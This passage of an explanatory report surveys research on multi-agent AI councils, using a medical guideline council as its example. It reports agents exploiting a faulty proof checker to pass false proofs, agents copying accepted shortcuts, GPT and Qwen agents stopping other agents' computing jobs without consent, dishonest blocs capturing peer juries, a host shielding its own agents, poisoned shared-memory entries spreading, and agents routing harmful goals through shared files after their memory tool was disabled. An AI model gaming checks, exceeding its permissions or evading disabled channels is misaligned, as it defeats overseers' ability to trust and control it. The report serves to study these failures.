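The agents in those teams shared a task, but on a larger council, a hospital group, a patients' association and the medical society might each send its own agent. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that serve different people but draw on the same limited resource. It compared a single agent acting for everyone, called a coordinator, with a team in which each person had an agent and the agents could exchange messages.

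The researchers ran 77 scenarios in four settings, with up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba. The table shows three of the settings for Claude Opus 5. Its first two rows give the value achieved as a share of the best possible. The third gives the share of urgent patients whom the agents booked in time while also rebooking the displaced patient.

| Task | Coordinator | Team | A remedy that worked |
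|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | A lead told to rank jobs by value |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | Telling every agent the order of priority |
| Booking urgent patients at a full clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | Telling agents not to pass patients on |

When agents shared a computing budget, those in larger teams were more likely to do nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, 66% of agents acted in teams of four, compared with 10% in teams of sixteen, or fewer than two agents per team on average. The scenarios differed between team sizes, so size may not explain the whole drop.

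Adding a lead with no jobs of its own improved the result at every team size, even when the lead could only give advice. In the merging task, Opus 5 did not need a lead once every agent knew the order of priority. A council with clear priorities may therefore sometimes work without giving anyone special powers.

The GPT and Qwen agents took such powers for themselves, stopping or shrinking other agents' computing jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually achieved a higher total value than runs of the same scenario without it, but the people whose jobs had stopped were worse off. If the medical society measured only how quickly its council finished, it could reward members who overrule the others.

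More communication did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams whose agents could only leave notes in shared patient records succeeded 81.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for teams whose agents could also message each other. Facts about some patients arrived over several calls. In 57% of the cases where an Opus 5 team failed one of these patients, the agent handling the case already had every relevant fact. It often booked the patient for a later day to avoid moving a routine appointment.

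New instructions raised the team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. They told agents not to send urgent patients elsewhere, to act on information from relatives, and to make the booking before ending the call. The team then did better than the coordinator, but the coordinator had not received the same instructions.

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged group meals and trips. The coordinator honoured a particular user's request about twice as often as the team did. In at least 94% of team runs, the agent that placed the order already had the request or had been sent it by another agent. But that agent had the request in view when it placed the order only 47% to 67% of the time.

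Paliskara and colleagues reran the failed cases. With Opus 5, the agents honoured the request in 47.4% of them when only a lead could place the order, hardly more than the 45.5% when they simply tried again. Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages raised the figure to 73.1%. The medical society could do the same by blocking the guideline's release until whoever approves it has opened every objection.

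### One hundred agents and a faulty checker

All of these agents were trying to do their jobs, but in a Google DeepMind study, some agents cheated. The technology site tbreak identifies the study as *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms* by Davide Paglieri and five colleagues. According to *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* (Constantin, 2026), the team set out to see how agents collaborate. It asked 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to prove 71 mathematical conjectures in Lean 4, a language that lets software check proofs.

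The agents had a public message board, private messages and a shared library that published every accepted proof. Their instructions prohibited cheating and warned that the system would detect it, but only the automatic checker enforced the rule. In the first 57 minutes, the agents solved 37 problems. Then one of them found a flaw that made the checker accept false proofs. Others copied the method from the library, and within 27 minutes the checker had accepted false proofs for the remaining 34 problems.

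According to the researchers' breakdown, reported in *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026), 62 agents never noticed the flaw. Of the 38 that did, nine cheated readily, five cheated after hesitating, and 24 refused and raised the alarm. The agents that refused warned their peers, filed bug reports and suggested repairs, and one stopped working in protest. But they couldn't withdraw a false proof or reopen a problem, and nobody was monitoring the channel for complaints.

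The rules also put honest agents at a disadvantage. Once the checker accepted a proof, the problem left the pool, so an agent still working on a real proof lost its chance. Some hesitant agents saw false proofs in the library and concluded that the warning about cheating was a bluff. The group had a single point of failure because all 100 members depended on one checker.

A study by Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School suggests that AI agents are much more likely to break a rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted. According to Newsroom America's *The Cat Anomaly #4* (2026), 94% of coding agents in one experiment did so, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Models varied, and Claude Opus 5.5 recognised the faulty test behind the shortcut in all 84 trials where it saw one. In a separate experiment, a reviewing model rejected almost every improper solution, but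 59 of 172 agents still broke the rules. Warnings from honest agents limited the spread in larger networks, even though those agents could not punish anyone.

### Juries with the power to expel

Google DeepMind's second study, *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, posted on 4 December 2026, gave agents those missing powers. It again used 100 agents and 71 conjectures, but most of the agents ran on newer models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Argon. The team ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions, according to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026).

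Without governance tools, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent. With them, the agents in the tested runs retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agents. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor each other. The 24 objectors in the first study might therefore have succeeded if they had been able to act, although the newer models may also have been better at spotting fraud.

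A dishonest bloc of about half the agents could abuse the same powers by taking over the juries of fellow agents and using them to expel honest members.

The danger grows as the share of dishonest agents approaches half. Suppose a jury of five, drawn at random from a large group, decides each expulsion by majority. If 14% of the agents are dishonest, the proportion that cheated in the first study, they hold a majority on about 2% of juries. If 40% are dishonest, they hold a majority on 32% of juries, and if half are, on half.

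Expulsions also change the pool for the next jury. Suppose both sides bring equally many accusations and each juror votes with its own side. A bloc that starts below half tends to shrink, because juries expel its members more often than they expel honest agents, while one that starts above half tends to grow. A bloc with 40% of the agents could still increase its share, but only by bringing more than about 3.2 times as many accusations as the honest side.

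Requiring juries to be unanimous would make takeovers harder. If half the agents were dishonest, only about 3% of juries would be entirely dishonest, but equally few would be entirely honest, so the group could rarely expel a real offender. The medical society could instead set different thresholds for different powers. One objection might be enough to hold back a recommendation, since the council can release it later. Removing a member should require more agreement, because a removed member can no longer object.

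The guideline council has three models and two people. If a majority could expel members, the models could remove both people without either person's vote.

In DeepMind's simulations, independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted takeovers better than ordinary peer juries. How well this would work elsewhere depends on whether the jurors have ties to the bloc. According to the theory of collusion, jurors that are copies of the accused agents might protect them even without an agreement.

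Expulsion can also go wrong without a dishonest bloc. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents shared a limited resource and made their own rules, with the power to penalise overuse, transfer resources or remove a member. When resources were abundant, self-government made the whole community's survival 22.5 percentage points more likely, but it gave no such advantage when scarcity was fatal. The agents' readiness to sacrifice each other also depended on one sentence of framing in their instructions. A council should therefore write its grounds for removal in advance and test how sensitive its members are to the wording.

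### A host that shielded its own agents

Even a fair jury can fail if someone else controls the evidence. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) studied this in a simulated town where agents could work, vote, steal and attack each other. In one of their four experiments, the agents belonged to three organisations. One organisation ran the central host, the software that decided which actions took effect and whether a complaint was proven.

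The town had no crime when the host was honest. When the host's organisation cheated, the host let its own agents commit 71 crimes, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of its organisation's false reports against innocent agents.

The researchers compared this host with a shared record of signed actions. Each organisation had its own copy and checked every new entry against the same rules, so no single organisation could approve a forbidden action. In ten runs, one organisation tried the same cheats, which led to no crimes or false convictions.

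The victims of the dishonest host kept filing complaints that had no effect, and none proposed removing any of the cheating organisation's agents, although the rules allowed it. The medical society therefore shouldn't assume that its members would notice a rigged procedure or act against it.

Another experiment tested whether punishment changes behaviour. Victims could report crimes from anywhere, and the record proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% when witnesses were the only evidence. But one agent, whose instructions made it prone to crime, committed at least 86% of the crimes and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. It typically committed its next crime within about an hour of game time. Offenders also targeted the agents that had reported them.

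This is consistent with DeepMind's success with expulsion, since an expelled agent can't offend again whether or not it has learned anything. For a council of AI models, blocking an action or suspending a member looks more dependable than a warning or a lower score. Members who report problems may also need protection from those they accuse.

These results warrant caution. Every agent ran a Grok model, which the researchers chose because an earlier Grok society had been especially violent. Two of the three researchers designed the protocol behind the shared record, and the agents had no way to attack it. The researchers did register their plans in advance and publish their code and data.

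The record is also limited to enforcing rules that a program can check. For the guideline, it could check that the methodologist signed the final version or that nobody closed an objection to their own work, but not whether the evidence for a recommendation justifies the word "should".

### Who should appoint the judges

If members choose juries from among themselves, a large enough bloc can take control. A host that judges complaints against its own agents can protect them. The medical society therefore shouldn't let the company that supplied the drafting model decide whether an objection to the draft was valid. The safety lead also shouldn't have the last word on complaints about their own changes.

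In a 2026 Anthropic experiment, 45 agents searched 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent that the researchers set up decided which findings were new and valid. This prevents the 45 agents from voting to accept their own mistakes, but it also makes the separate agent a single point of failure, especially if it runs on the same model as the others.

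The society could spread that risk by appointing several judges who had no part in the draft, including people and models from other companies. It could choose them separately for each dispute, so members could not tell in advance whom to win over. Any member could pause a recommendation, but only people outside the council could remove a member. Those people would also receive complaints about the council, giving objectors the working channel that DeepMind's first group lacked.

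The society would still depend on whoever makes these appointments, but that person doesn't need to be able to check sixty recommendations. It is easier to find out whether a judge has a stake in the result, and to test candidates on old guidelines whose errors are already known.

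## Experiments on shared memory

Judges with no stake in the result can still make the same mistakes if they all read the same faulty notes. Councils often keep a shared memory of notes so that every member can start from the same facts and learn from past cases, and so that people can reconstruct a decision later. For example, a model that joins the guideline council in its third week does not have to start again.

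### How an entry is written and used

Suppose one of the council's models reads a trial and writes a note: "Patients with one or two small polyps can wait longer for their next examination." The memory system files the note, and may shorten it or merge it with similar ones. Weeks later, another member works on a related recommendation. The system finds the notes that most closely resemble the question and adds them to that member's instructions. The member reasons from them and saves its own conclusion to the memory system, where a third member may find it.

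Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, divide the life cycle of an agent's memory into writing, storing, retrieving, using, sharing, and forgetting or rolling back. Errors can enter early, even when nobody intends harm. In one experiment they describe, a user made a claim in one session, and the agent's notes sometimes recorded it more confidently than the user had stated it. Editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less in a later session. A council's memory could therefore record a tentative suggestion as a firm recommendation before any member starts drafting.

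*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni et al., 2026) reviewed 435 works on agents with lasting memory. It found more research on storing and retrieving entries than on correcting or removing them, and rollback was the rarest capability. The paper suggests asking six questions about every entry: what permits it to influence an action, who may use it, whether anyone can change it, where it came from, whether the system can reverse its effects, and whether it is evidence, a preference or a command. The last question matters because evidence, preferences and commands all reach a model as text in the same prompt, so a note about a past committee's preferred wording may sway an AI member as much as a trial result.

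### The case for a common record

*Human-Machine Social Hybrid Intelligence* (Melih, Singh and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common record, the Shared Cognitive Space, which stores a situation as structured objects instead of messages. For example, an agent that detects a fire in building B-101 changes the building's status to "on fire" and attaches the video as evidence. People see one alert instead of a stream of chat, and AI agents can query the same record precisely. An append-only log keeps every change with its time and author for audits.

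The researchers tested the design on a simulated chemical spill, which teams of three human experts and five AI agents had 60 minutes to contain. With the full system, casualties averaged 31.5. Replacing the common record with a chat log raised that average to 142.8 and the experts' workload score from 24.7 to 75.1.

A chat log is also a shared record, so this comparison supports structuring the record more than it supports having one. The evidence is also weak, because only six experts took part, the researchers built the simulator themselves, and the paper still calls one of its figures a placeholder. If the result holds, the team depended heavily on the record. Without it, the team did worse than a simpler arrangement that averaged 112.9 casualties, in which the agents wrote a plan and one person accepted or rejected it. The record, which Melih and colleagues call the "single source of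 truth", may therefore also be a single point of failure.

### How an old preference reaches new members

A record can pass on preferences as well as false facts. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) had an agent write four answers to each of a set of open-ended questions. An evaluator biased towards longer answers chose one of the four for each question, and the chosen answers went into memory. A second agent, whose own evaluator had no such bias, then answered new questions with access to those memories. Liu compared its behaviour with that of the same agent using memories from an unbiased evaluator.

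The measure was the Wasserstein distance between the two sets of scores, or how many points, on average, the scores in one set would have to move to match the other. For an older DeepSeek chat model, the distance was 13.18 when the system stored the answers without losing any information. It fell to 2.03 when a model summarised them first, probably because summarising shortens long answers.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret. Liu defines an evaluator's score as lying between 0 and 1, so the reported difference of 13 must use some other scale. The biased evaluator's choices averaged 298 words and the unbiased evaluator's 290, a small difference. The experiment used only six test questions, with three repetitions. It is evidence that a preference can spread through memory, but not that the effect is large.

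The preference could spread because the stored answers influence the agent that reads them, or because the search favours biased answers. Liu isolated the first effect by having the agent read randomly chosen memories from the biased store, and the second by having a model rewrite the stored answers to remove the bias while leaving the search unchanged. Both effects contributed, and the content of the answers contributed slightly more than the search.

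Liu's summary that content dominates is too strong for that comparison. It fits another result better, in which the distance from normal behaviour after the rewriting was 0.70, about a tenth of the total of 6.82. The paper does not reconcile the two results. Content could well matter more, since a model tends to imitate the examples it is given, however the system chose them. If so, a council with biased entries would have to correct them, because a better search would still return them.

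The effect fell from 9.7 when all the memories were biased to 1.2 when a fifth were. It disappeared in the newer DeepSeek V4-Pro and in a single run with Claude Sonnet 4.6. A preference for answers that cite authorities did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs, although an earlier run that Liu could not replicate had suggested it would. A preference for length may therefore pose little risk to a society using current models. The society would still need to test whether other preferences it cares about, such as one for strong wording, can spread.

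Preferences may also outlast factual errors. In *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, Wang (2026) contaminated agents' working state with preferences and false facts. In ten trials with the small model Llama-3.1-8B, a preference still affected every answer ten turns later, while the model corrected every false fact. GPT-4o-mini also corrected false facts, but two Qwen models did not. A model that knows the capital of France can reject a note naming Lyon, but it has no similar knowledge for checking a false note about how the society likes its recommendations worded.

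### How far a harmful entry spreads

Deliberately harmful entries are a harder test. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) measured how far such entries spread in five memory systems. One agent, running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, worked through 93 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. It began each task with only what the memory returned from earlier ones, so in each later task it resembled a new council member opening the record.

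| Memory system | Entry stored | Entry returned in later tasks | Later tasks where the agent acted on it | Sequences with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

Four of the systems stored nearly every harmful entry, but they differed widely in how often they returned them. Graphiti kept full records of past sessions but returned only short facts extracted from them, which often omitted the harmful part. Even when an entry came back, the agent acted on it less than a quarter of the time. Tailoring the entries to each memory system raised the share of later tasks affected to between 9% and 46%.

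The harmful entries also multiplied. Depending on the system, 18% to 40% of the retrievals that contained a harmful entry included a copy written or altered after the original. Deleting the original would have left those copies in place, much as false proofs remained in the shared library of DeepMind's agents.

The entry did less harm when the memory was fuller. When the store already held about 50 harmless conversations and the tasks ranged over all four fields, the agent acted on the entry in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never with Letta. With Memora, 45% of sequences still contained at least one affected task, and one is enough to cause harm if that task is the release of a guideline.

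Errors can also grow as work passes from member to member. In Wang's tests, contamination rose from 40% to 75% over four stages when nobody checked the work between stages. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports 29,000 runs testing faulty messages between agents, in which 21% of failures gave no immediate signal. Teams without a hierarchy still completed 53% of their tasks, compared with about 3% for chains and hierarchies, because the correct evidence could reach members by another path. The guideline council could provide such a path by giving every member the original papers as well as the notes.

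### Recording sources and limiting who may write

If every entry names its source, members can see that three notes come from one paper and count them as one piece of evidence. In *Replicating Belief, Not Bits*, He and Yu (2026) propose keeping a log of evidence that nobody can alter and a separate record of members' conclusions, each linked to the evidence or earlier conclusions behind it. A trial's results would go in the log, and "this justifies a strong recommendation" would go in the record of conclusions. He and Yu have tested the idea only in preliminary simulations.

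An entry can be false even when its source is known. Lin and colleagues describe a study in which plain false statements got past a content filter. Giving less weight to untrusted sources could restore accuracy, but it could also exclude legitimate evidence. Entries also need dates. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) lists outdated facts that keep spreading and unresolved contradictions among the main ways shared memory fails.

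The society could also limit who may write to the shared memory. Lin and colleagues would require every entry to have an authenticated author and to pass an authorisation check. Any model on the council might propose a note, for example, but only the methodologist could mark a citation as verified. An unauthorised member then couldn't certify its own work, though the methodologist could still make a mistake.

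Such rules also protect only the channels they cover. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, researchers gave agents harmful goals and switched off their memory tool. Some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files instead.

### Sealed first judgments

Members can also judge a question before they open the record. In *POIROT*, Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026) tested this on teams of agents that had failed at a task. Each agent voted privately on which part of the system had caused the failure. In one version, agents voted after reviewing the session independently. In another, before voting, they read a shared document with everyone's reports and a list of the suspects that more than one agent had named.

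The independent version beat a single model acting as evaluator in all nine combinations of model and test, by up to 50 percentage points. Reading the shared document made the agents converge on the same suspect, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other broke up that agreement but did not restore the lost accuracy, and it took much more computation.

These agents had each done a different part of the work, so their first judgments contained different information. A council whose members all read the same papers would probably gain less from sealing first judgments. Each test also had a known culprit, unlike a disputed recommendation.

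Suppose the five-member guideline council's shared memory wrongly lists citation 112 as support for recommendation 31, when the trial excluded the patients that the recommendation covers. Assume that each member who reads the trial has a 60% chance of noticing the error. Members who see the entry first open the trial only one time in five, so each has a 12% chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of the five objects is then 47%. In the other 53% of cases, the entry stays in the memory and appears to have five endorsements.

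Now suppose that all five must read the trial and submit a judgment before the record opens. If their mistakes are independent, at least one objects 99% of the time. The system keeps the sealed judgments, so an objection remains visible even if its author gives way after reading the entry. The council can also seal only some of its members' judgments:

| Arrangement | Chance that someone objects | Average readings of the trial |
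|---|---|---|
| All five see the entry first | 47% | 1.0 |
| Two judge first, three see the entry first | 89% | 2.6 |
| All five judge first | 99% | 5.0 |

For 400 citations, full sealing would take 2,000 readings instead of about 400. Sealing two members' judgments provides most of the protection for about half the work of sealing all five. Sealing doesn't help when the members share the error. If they share one draw 40% of the time, as in the earlier examples, full sealing catches the wrong entry 83% of the time. It would not catch the error if the trial report itself misstated which patients took part.

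Sealing also delays useful help. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) notes that early advice can supply knowledge a person lacks, while a private first judgment can preserve information that advice would suppress. The council could get some of both benefits by sharing the evidence at the start and sealing only the conclusions. Jain and colleagues' fact-checkers did best when they saw what the AI had found but not its verdict.

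Recording each member's first judgment, and when that member saw the others' judgments, also helps later auditors tell whether two members made the same mistake independently or one copied the other. Telling models to resist their peers is a poor substitute, because models that resist wrong peers usually also ignore right ones, according to *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026).

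### Checking work between members

A check is less reliable when the checker reads the same contaminated material. When Wang asked models to reconsider their answers within the same session, the results ranged from a 45% reduction in contamination to a 14% increase. When the check ran in a separate context without the contaminated material, contamination fell by 20% to 79%. The median reduction was 36.5%, so even the better method typically left more than half of the contamination.

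Comparing answers with clean references worked best, with a median reduction of 100%. But those references dated from before the contamination, and a council rarely has a correct answer to compare against. For some entries, the original source can serve as the reference. A checker could receive the trial and recommendation 31, without the note that connects them, and decide whether the trial supports the recommendation.

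### Withdrawing what rests on a bad entry

Once the council finds the error in citation 112, it needs to delete the entry and check everything that relied on it. Members may have used the entry in the evidence summary for recommendation 31, in the decision to label that recommendation "strong", and in a note on recommendation 32 that also cites two other trials. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that follows recorded links from a faulty entry to everything that relied on it. The method keeps items that have independent support, withdraws unsupported ones, and redoes only the work needed for a new answer.

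Here, the method would remove the summary and the label but keep the note on recommendation 32. Keeping the note might be a mistake, because the method keeps any conclusion that has at least one sound source, without checking whether that source supports all of it. A person should reread the note.

The researchers tested their method on 150 cases from shopping, travel and customer support. It produced a correct new answer in 85.3% of them, compared with 77.3% when a model decided what to repair, and it used 41.8% fewer model calls. But the error later returned in 26.6% of cases, compared with 12.1% for the model-led repair. On 50 cases adapted from longer tasks, the method recovered 68.0%, compared with 54.0% for the next best method, and the error returned in 5.9%. The slower, broader model-led repair may be the better choice for a record that will shape future guidelines.

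Both repairs assume that someone has identified the faulty entry, and the targeted one also needs a record of what each conclusion relied on. That record may not have to include everything members read. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), a model recorded only the entries that materially supported each conclusion. These records linked a corrected fact to about half of everything derived from it, but to 95% to 100% of the conclusions that had become outdated. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) proposes withdrawing all affected entries before rebuilding any, so that members don't keep using the old ones in the meantime.

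Withdrawing a source destroys fewer notes when each note covers less material. Lin and colleagues describe a system that, when a source is deleted, also deletes every note whose writer could see it. Removing 1% of a set of conversations erased 73.0% of the notes when the model had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time. The guideline council would do better with one note per citation than one per chapter.

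Rollback also can't reverse what people have done outside the record. If the society has published recommendation 31, hospitals may have rescheduled patients because of it, and the society will have to send them a correction.

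## Councils in use

Software companies now offer small councils as features of research assistants and coding tools. Most have two to four AI members and handle one request at a time, and a person decides what to do with the result. They differ in which member decides the final answer and in how much of the members' disagreement the person can see.

### Who has the last word

| System | Members | Who settles the final version | What the person sees |
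|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's LLM Council | Four models from four companies | A "chairman" model | The combined answer, with each model's own answer in a separate tab |
| Perplexity's Model Council | Three models | A separate model | One combined answer |
| Microsoft's Council | One Anthropic and one OpenAI model | The person | Both full reports and a summary |
| Microsoft's Critique | A writer and a reviewer | The reviewer | One revised report |
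| GitHub's Rubber Duck | A coding agent and a reviewer | The coding agent | The agent's summary of the criticism |

LLM Council is a hobby project that Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, published in late 2025. He presented it as an alternative to asking one favourite provider, in a description quoted in Language Log's *LLM Council*. According to VentureBeat's *A weekend vibe code hack by Andrej Karpathy*, the four models answer separately, then evaluate each other's answers without knowing who wrote them. A chairman model reads the answers and evaluations and writes the final reply. Karpathy gave that job to Google's Gemini 3, which was also a member, so it made the final judgment on its own answer. Every request also went through one broker, OpenRouter, so an outage there would have made all four models unavailable at once.

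Karpathy used the program to read a book. The models consistently praised GPT-5.1's answers most, but he found them too wordy and preferred Gemini's. This is one reader's taste, though it fits the experiments in which length swayed AI judges.

Perplexity, an AI search company, introduced its council after internal data showed that the best model varied by task, according to Design Compass' *Perflexity Model Council, combining answers from multiple AIs* (2026). CIOL's *Perplexity's Model Council aims to fix the model choice problem* describes the council as a way to help users who don't know which model to trust. Voting theory supports using a council in that situation. But the model that combines the council's three answers then has to identify the best one, which the user couldn't do.

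Microsoft added two councils, Critique and Council, to Researcher, an agent that writes reports from the web and a company's own documents. In Critique, one model plans the work and writes a draft, and a second checks the sources, looks for gaps and produces an improved version. In Council, two models write separate reports, and a third summarises where they agree and differ. Readers can still see both reports and check whether the summary has dropped an objection. Critique, which delivers a single report, is the default.

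GitHub named Rubber Duck after programmers' habit of explaining their code to a toy duck. At first, an OpenAI model reviewed the work of Claude models. In May 2026, GitHub added a Claude reviewer for sessions that run on GPT (GitHub, 2026). The reviewer can read the code but not change it. It sorts its objections into blocking issues, lesser issues and suggestions.

Even a "blocking" issue doesn't stop the work. According to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*, the coding agent decides what to do with the criticism and summarises it for the user. It usually decides when to ask for a review, although the user can request one at any time. If the agent underestimates an objection, the user may never learn how serious the reviewer thought it was. A medical society that adopted this design for its guideline would in effect let the drafting model decide what to do about objections to its own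 draft.

### What the makers measured

GitHub tested its reviewer on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems from open-source projects. Having GPT-5.4 review Claude Sonnet 4.6's work closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. That could be many problems or few, depending on the size of the gap. On long problems involving at least three files, the pair scored 3.8% higher than Sonnet alone.

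Opus working alone still did better than the pair. GitHub doesn't report how GPT-5.4 did alone, so the best-member baseline is missing. If GPT-5.4 could solve as many problems as the pair, users would do better to give it the whole job. GitHub also doesn't compare the pair with Sonnet reviewing its own work, so some of the gain may come from having a second look rather than from using a different model.

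GitHub describes three bugs that the reviewer caught. In one, a scheduler would have started and immediately exited without running any jobs. In another, a loop kept overwriting the same entry, which removed three of four categories from every search without producing an error. In the third, new code had stopped saving a value that three other files still needed. All three are hard to notice but easy to confirm once pointed out. But GitHub chose these examples, and it doesn't report how many false alarms the reviewer raised or how many sound objections the coding agent ignored.

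Microsoft reports results only for Critique. *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), a post on the company's blog, gives scores on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 research tasks in ten fields. Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity's research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the benchmark's original paper. This compares two companies' entire products, so the second model may not be the reason for the difference.

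The comparison with single-model Researcher is more useful. Critique raised scores for breadth and depth by 3.33 points, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. The improvement was statistically clear in eight of the ten fields. But Critique did more work on each report, and Microsoft did not give a single model an equivalent second pass.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 graded the reports, and OpenAI also supplied one of the models that produced them. Microsoft describes GPT-5.2 as the strictest of the three judges in the benchmark's paper, but a strict judge can still give higher grades to reports in the style of related models. Grades from a judge made by a company with no model in Critique would help show whether that happened here.

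### Errors caught and errors that reached users

Vijayaraghavan and colleagues report figures on how a council performs for paying customers, which benchmarks can't show. They all work for the company that sells the system, a "team of rivals" in which critics can veto other agents' work. The critics accepted the first attempt in 130 of 522 customer sessions. They demanded changes in the other 392, after which users accepted the result in 351 sessions and rejected it in 41.

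The company reports a success rate of 92.1%, which includes the 130 sessions in which the critics demanded nothing. When the critics intervened, users accepted 89.5% of the results. Neither figure measures correctness, because nobody independently checked the work that users accepted. The number of errors that reached users could therefore be much higher than 41. It could also be lower, since some users rejected results over matters of taste, such as chart colours.

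The number of errors caught is uncertain too. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues assume that every session in which a critic demanded changes contained an error, which gives an initial error rate of 75%. They acknowledge that they couldn't measure how often critics rejected sound work. They argue that repeated attempts correct such mistakes, but a wrong rejection still wastes time and might make the result worse.

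Of the 351 sessions that the critics corrected, the code critic corrected 337 and the chart critic seven. A final critic, which compared the result with what the user had asked for, received the 48 remaining problem sessions and corrected seven. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues attribute the other 41 to ambiguous requests, personal preferences and unusual cases, which critics can't resolve without more information. The guideline council might have the same difficulty if its models had the clinical evidence but not the society's goals for the guideline.

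In the company's main example, the system checked nine invoices against an expense report and matched eight of them. The code critic detected that the program had failed to extract some invoice numbers, dates and amounts, and sent the work back until the fields were complete. This was useful, but a short program that rejects empty fields could probably have done the same. The stakes were modest because the eight matched invoices totaled only $4,678.25. Neither this account nor GitHub's describes a severe failure that a council prevented in real use. Such failures may be too rare to appear in 522 sessions, so the success rate is weak evidence of whether the critics would stop one.

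The company reports a 38.6% overhead, which is the share of credits that repeat attempts used in the 392 corrected sessions. Repeat attempts therefore used about 63% as many credits as first attempts. Over two-thirds of the credits for repeat attempts went to the 109 sessions that needed at least six more rounds. A council could save money by escalating such cases to a person earlier, since one answer may clear up an ambiguous request.

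The company compared the team with a single agent by having both repeat one invoice task with a known answer. The team was right in 18 of 20 runs and the single agent in 6 of 10. The difference is large, but with so few runs it could be due to chance. The team's two failures show that a wrong answer can get past all its critics.

*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (Bandara, Hewa and colleagues, 2025) describes systems for writing podcasts, reading dental photographs and diagnosing psychiatric disorders. Several models answer separately, then another model, the reasoning agent, makes the final decision alone. For these three systems, the paper gives worked examples rather than counts of errors caught and missed.

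The dental example shows how a consensus can lose correct answers. Three models graded gum inflammation around each tooth from 0 to 3. The first graded all six inflamed positions in the upper jaw correctly. The other two gave one of those positions too high a grade, and the final report leaned towards their grade.

The lower jaw had the worst inflammation, but only the third model reported any there. It found all six inflamed positions and graded four correctly. Because the other models reported no inflammation there, the reasoning agent counted them as disagreeing and called the third model's findings less reliable. But it also recommended that a clinician check the lower jaw or take more images. A dentist who followed this advice would probably have found the problem, so here escalation made up for a weakness in the consensus rule.

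The instructions in the other two systems create similar risks. In the podcast system, the reasoning agent must prefer details that appear in several drafts and rely on the drafts alone. If two drafts misread the same news article, the agent can't check them against the original. In the psychiatric system, the diagnosing models are instructed not to express uncertainty unless no diagnosis fits. This hides some of the doubt that the reasoning agent needs to judge how much confidence the final diagnosis deserves.

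### One AI reviewer for a whole conference

The largest use of AI in peer review so far was at AAAI-26, a major AI conference. According to King and Worthington, each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review had a mixed panel of human reviewers and one AI reviewer, whose review was clearly labelled.

The organisers surveyed authors, reviewers and committee members. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that participants generally found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human reviews on technical accuracy and research suggestions. They also found that the AI misread some equations and tables, wrote too much, and had trouble separating serious problems from minor ones. The last fault matters on a council because someone else then has to sort them.

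The survey results are opinions about the reviews, collected by the people who ran the pilot. OpenAI sponsored the pilot with computing credits. Because every paper under full review received an AI review, there was no control group, so the survey can't show whether the AI reviews led to better decisions or papers.

The AI review was one of several opinions on each paper, but the same system reviewed all 22,977 papers at the conference. If it misread a certain kind of table, it could repeat the mistake wherever that kind of table appeared, whereas a careless human reviewer affects only a few papers. Adding more models might not help much, because the eight AI reviewers in the panel experiment all missed many of the same weaknesses.

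Comparisons of human and AI reviewers at journals have had mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles at *BMJ Open*, in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who didn't know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria. In King and Worthington's own experiment, reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 contained incorrect claims at about a third the rate of human reviews. But King and Worthington did not measure whether the reviews improved the papers, or what would happen if science as a whole switched to AI reviewers.

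### People and a model checking each other

AAAI-26 added an AI review to the human ones. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) propose in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* that people and models instead check each other's reviews before those reviews can influence a decision. Under their plan, whoever writes a critique does not decide how much it counts.

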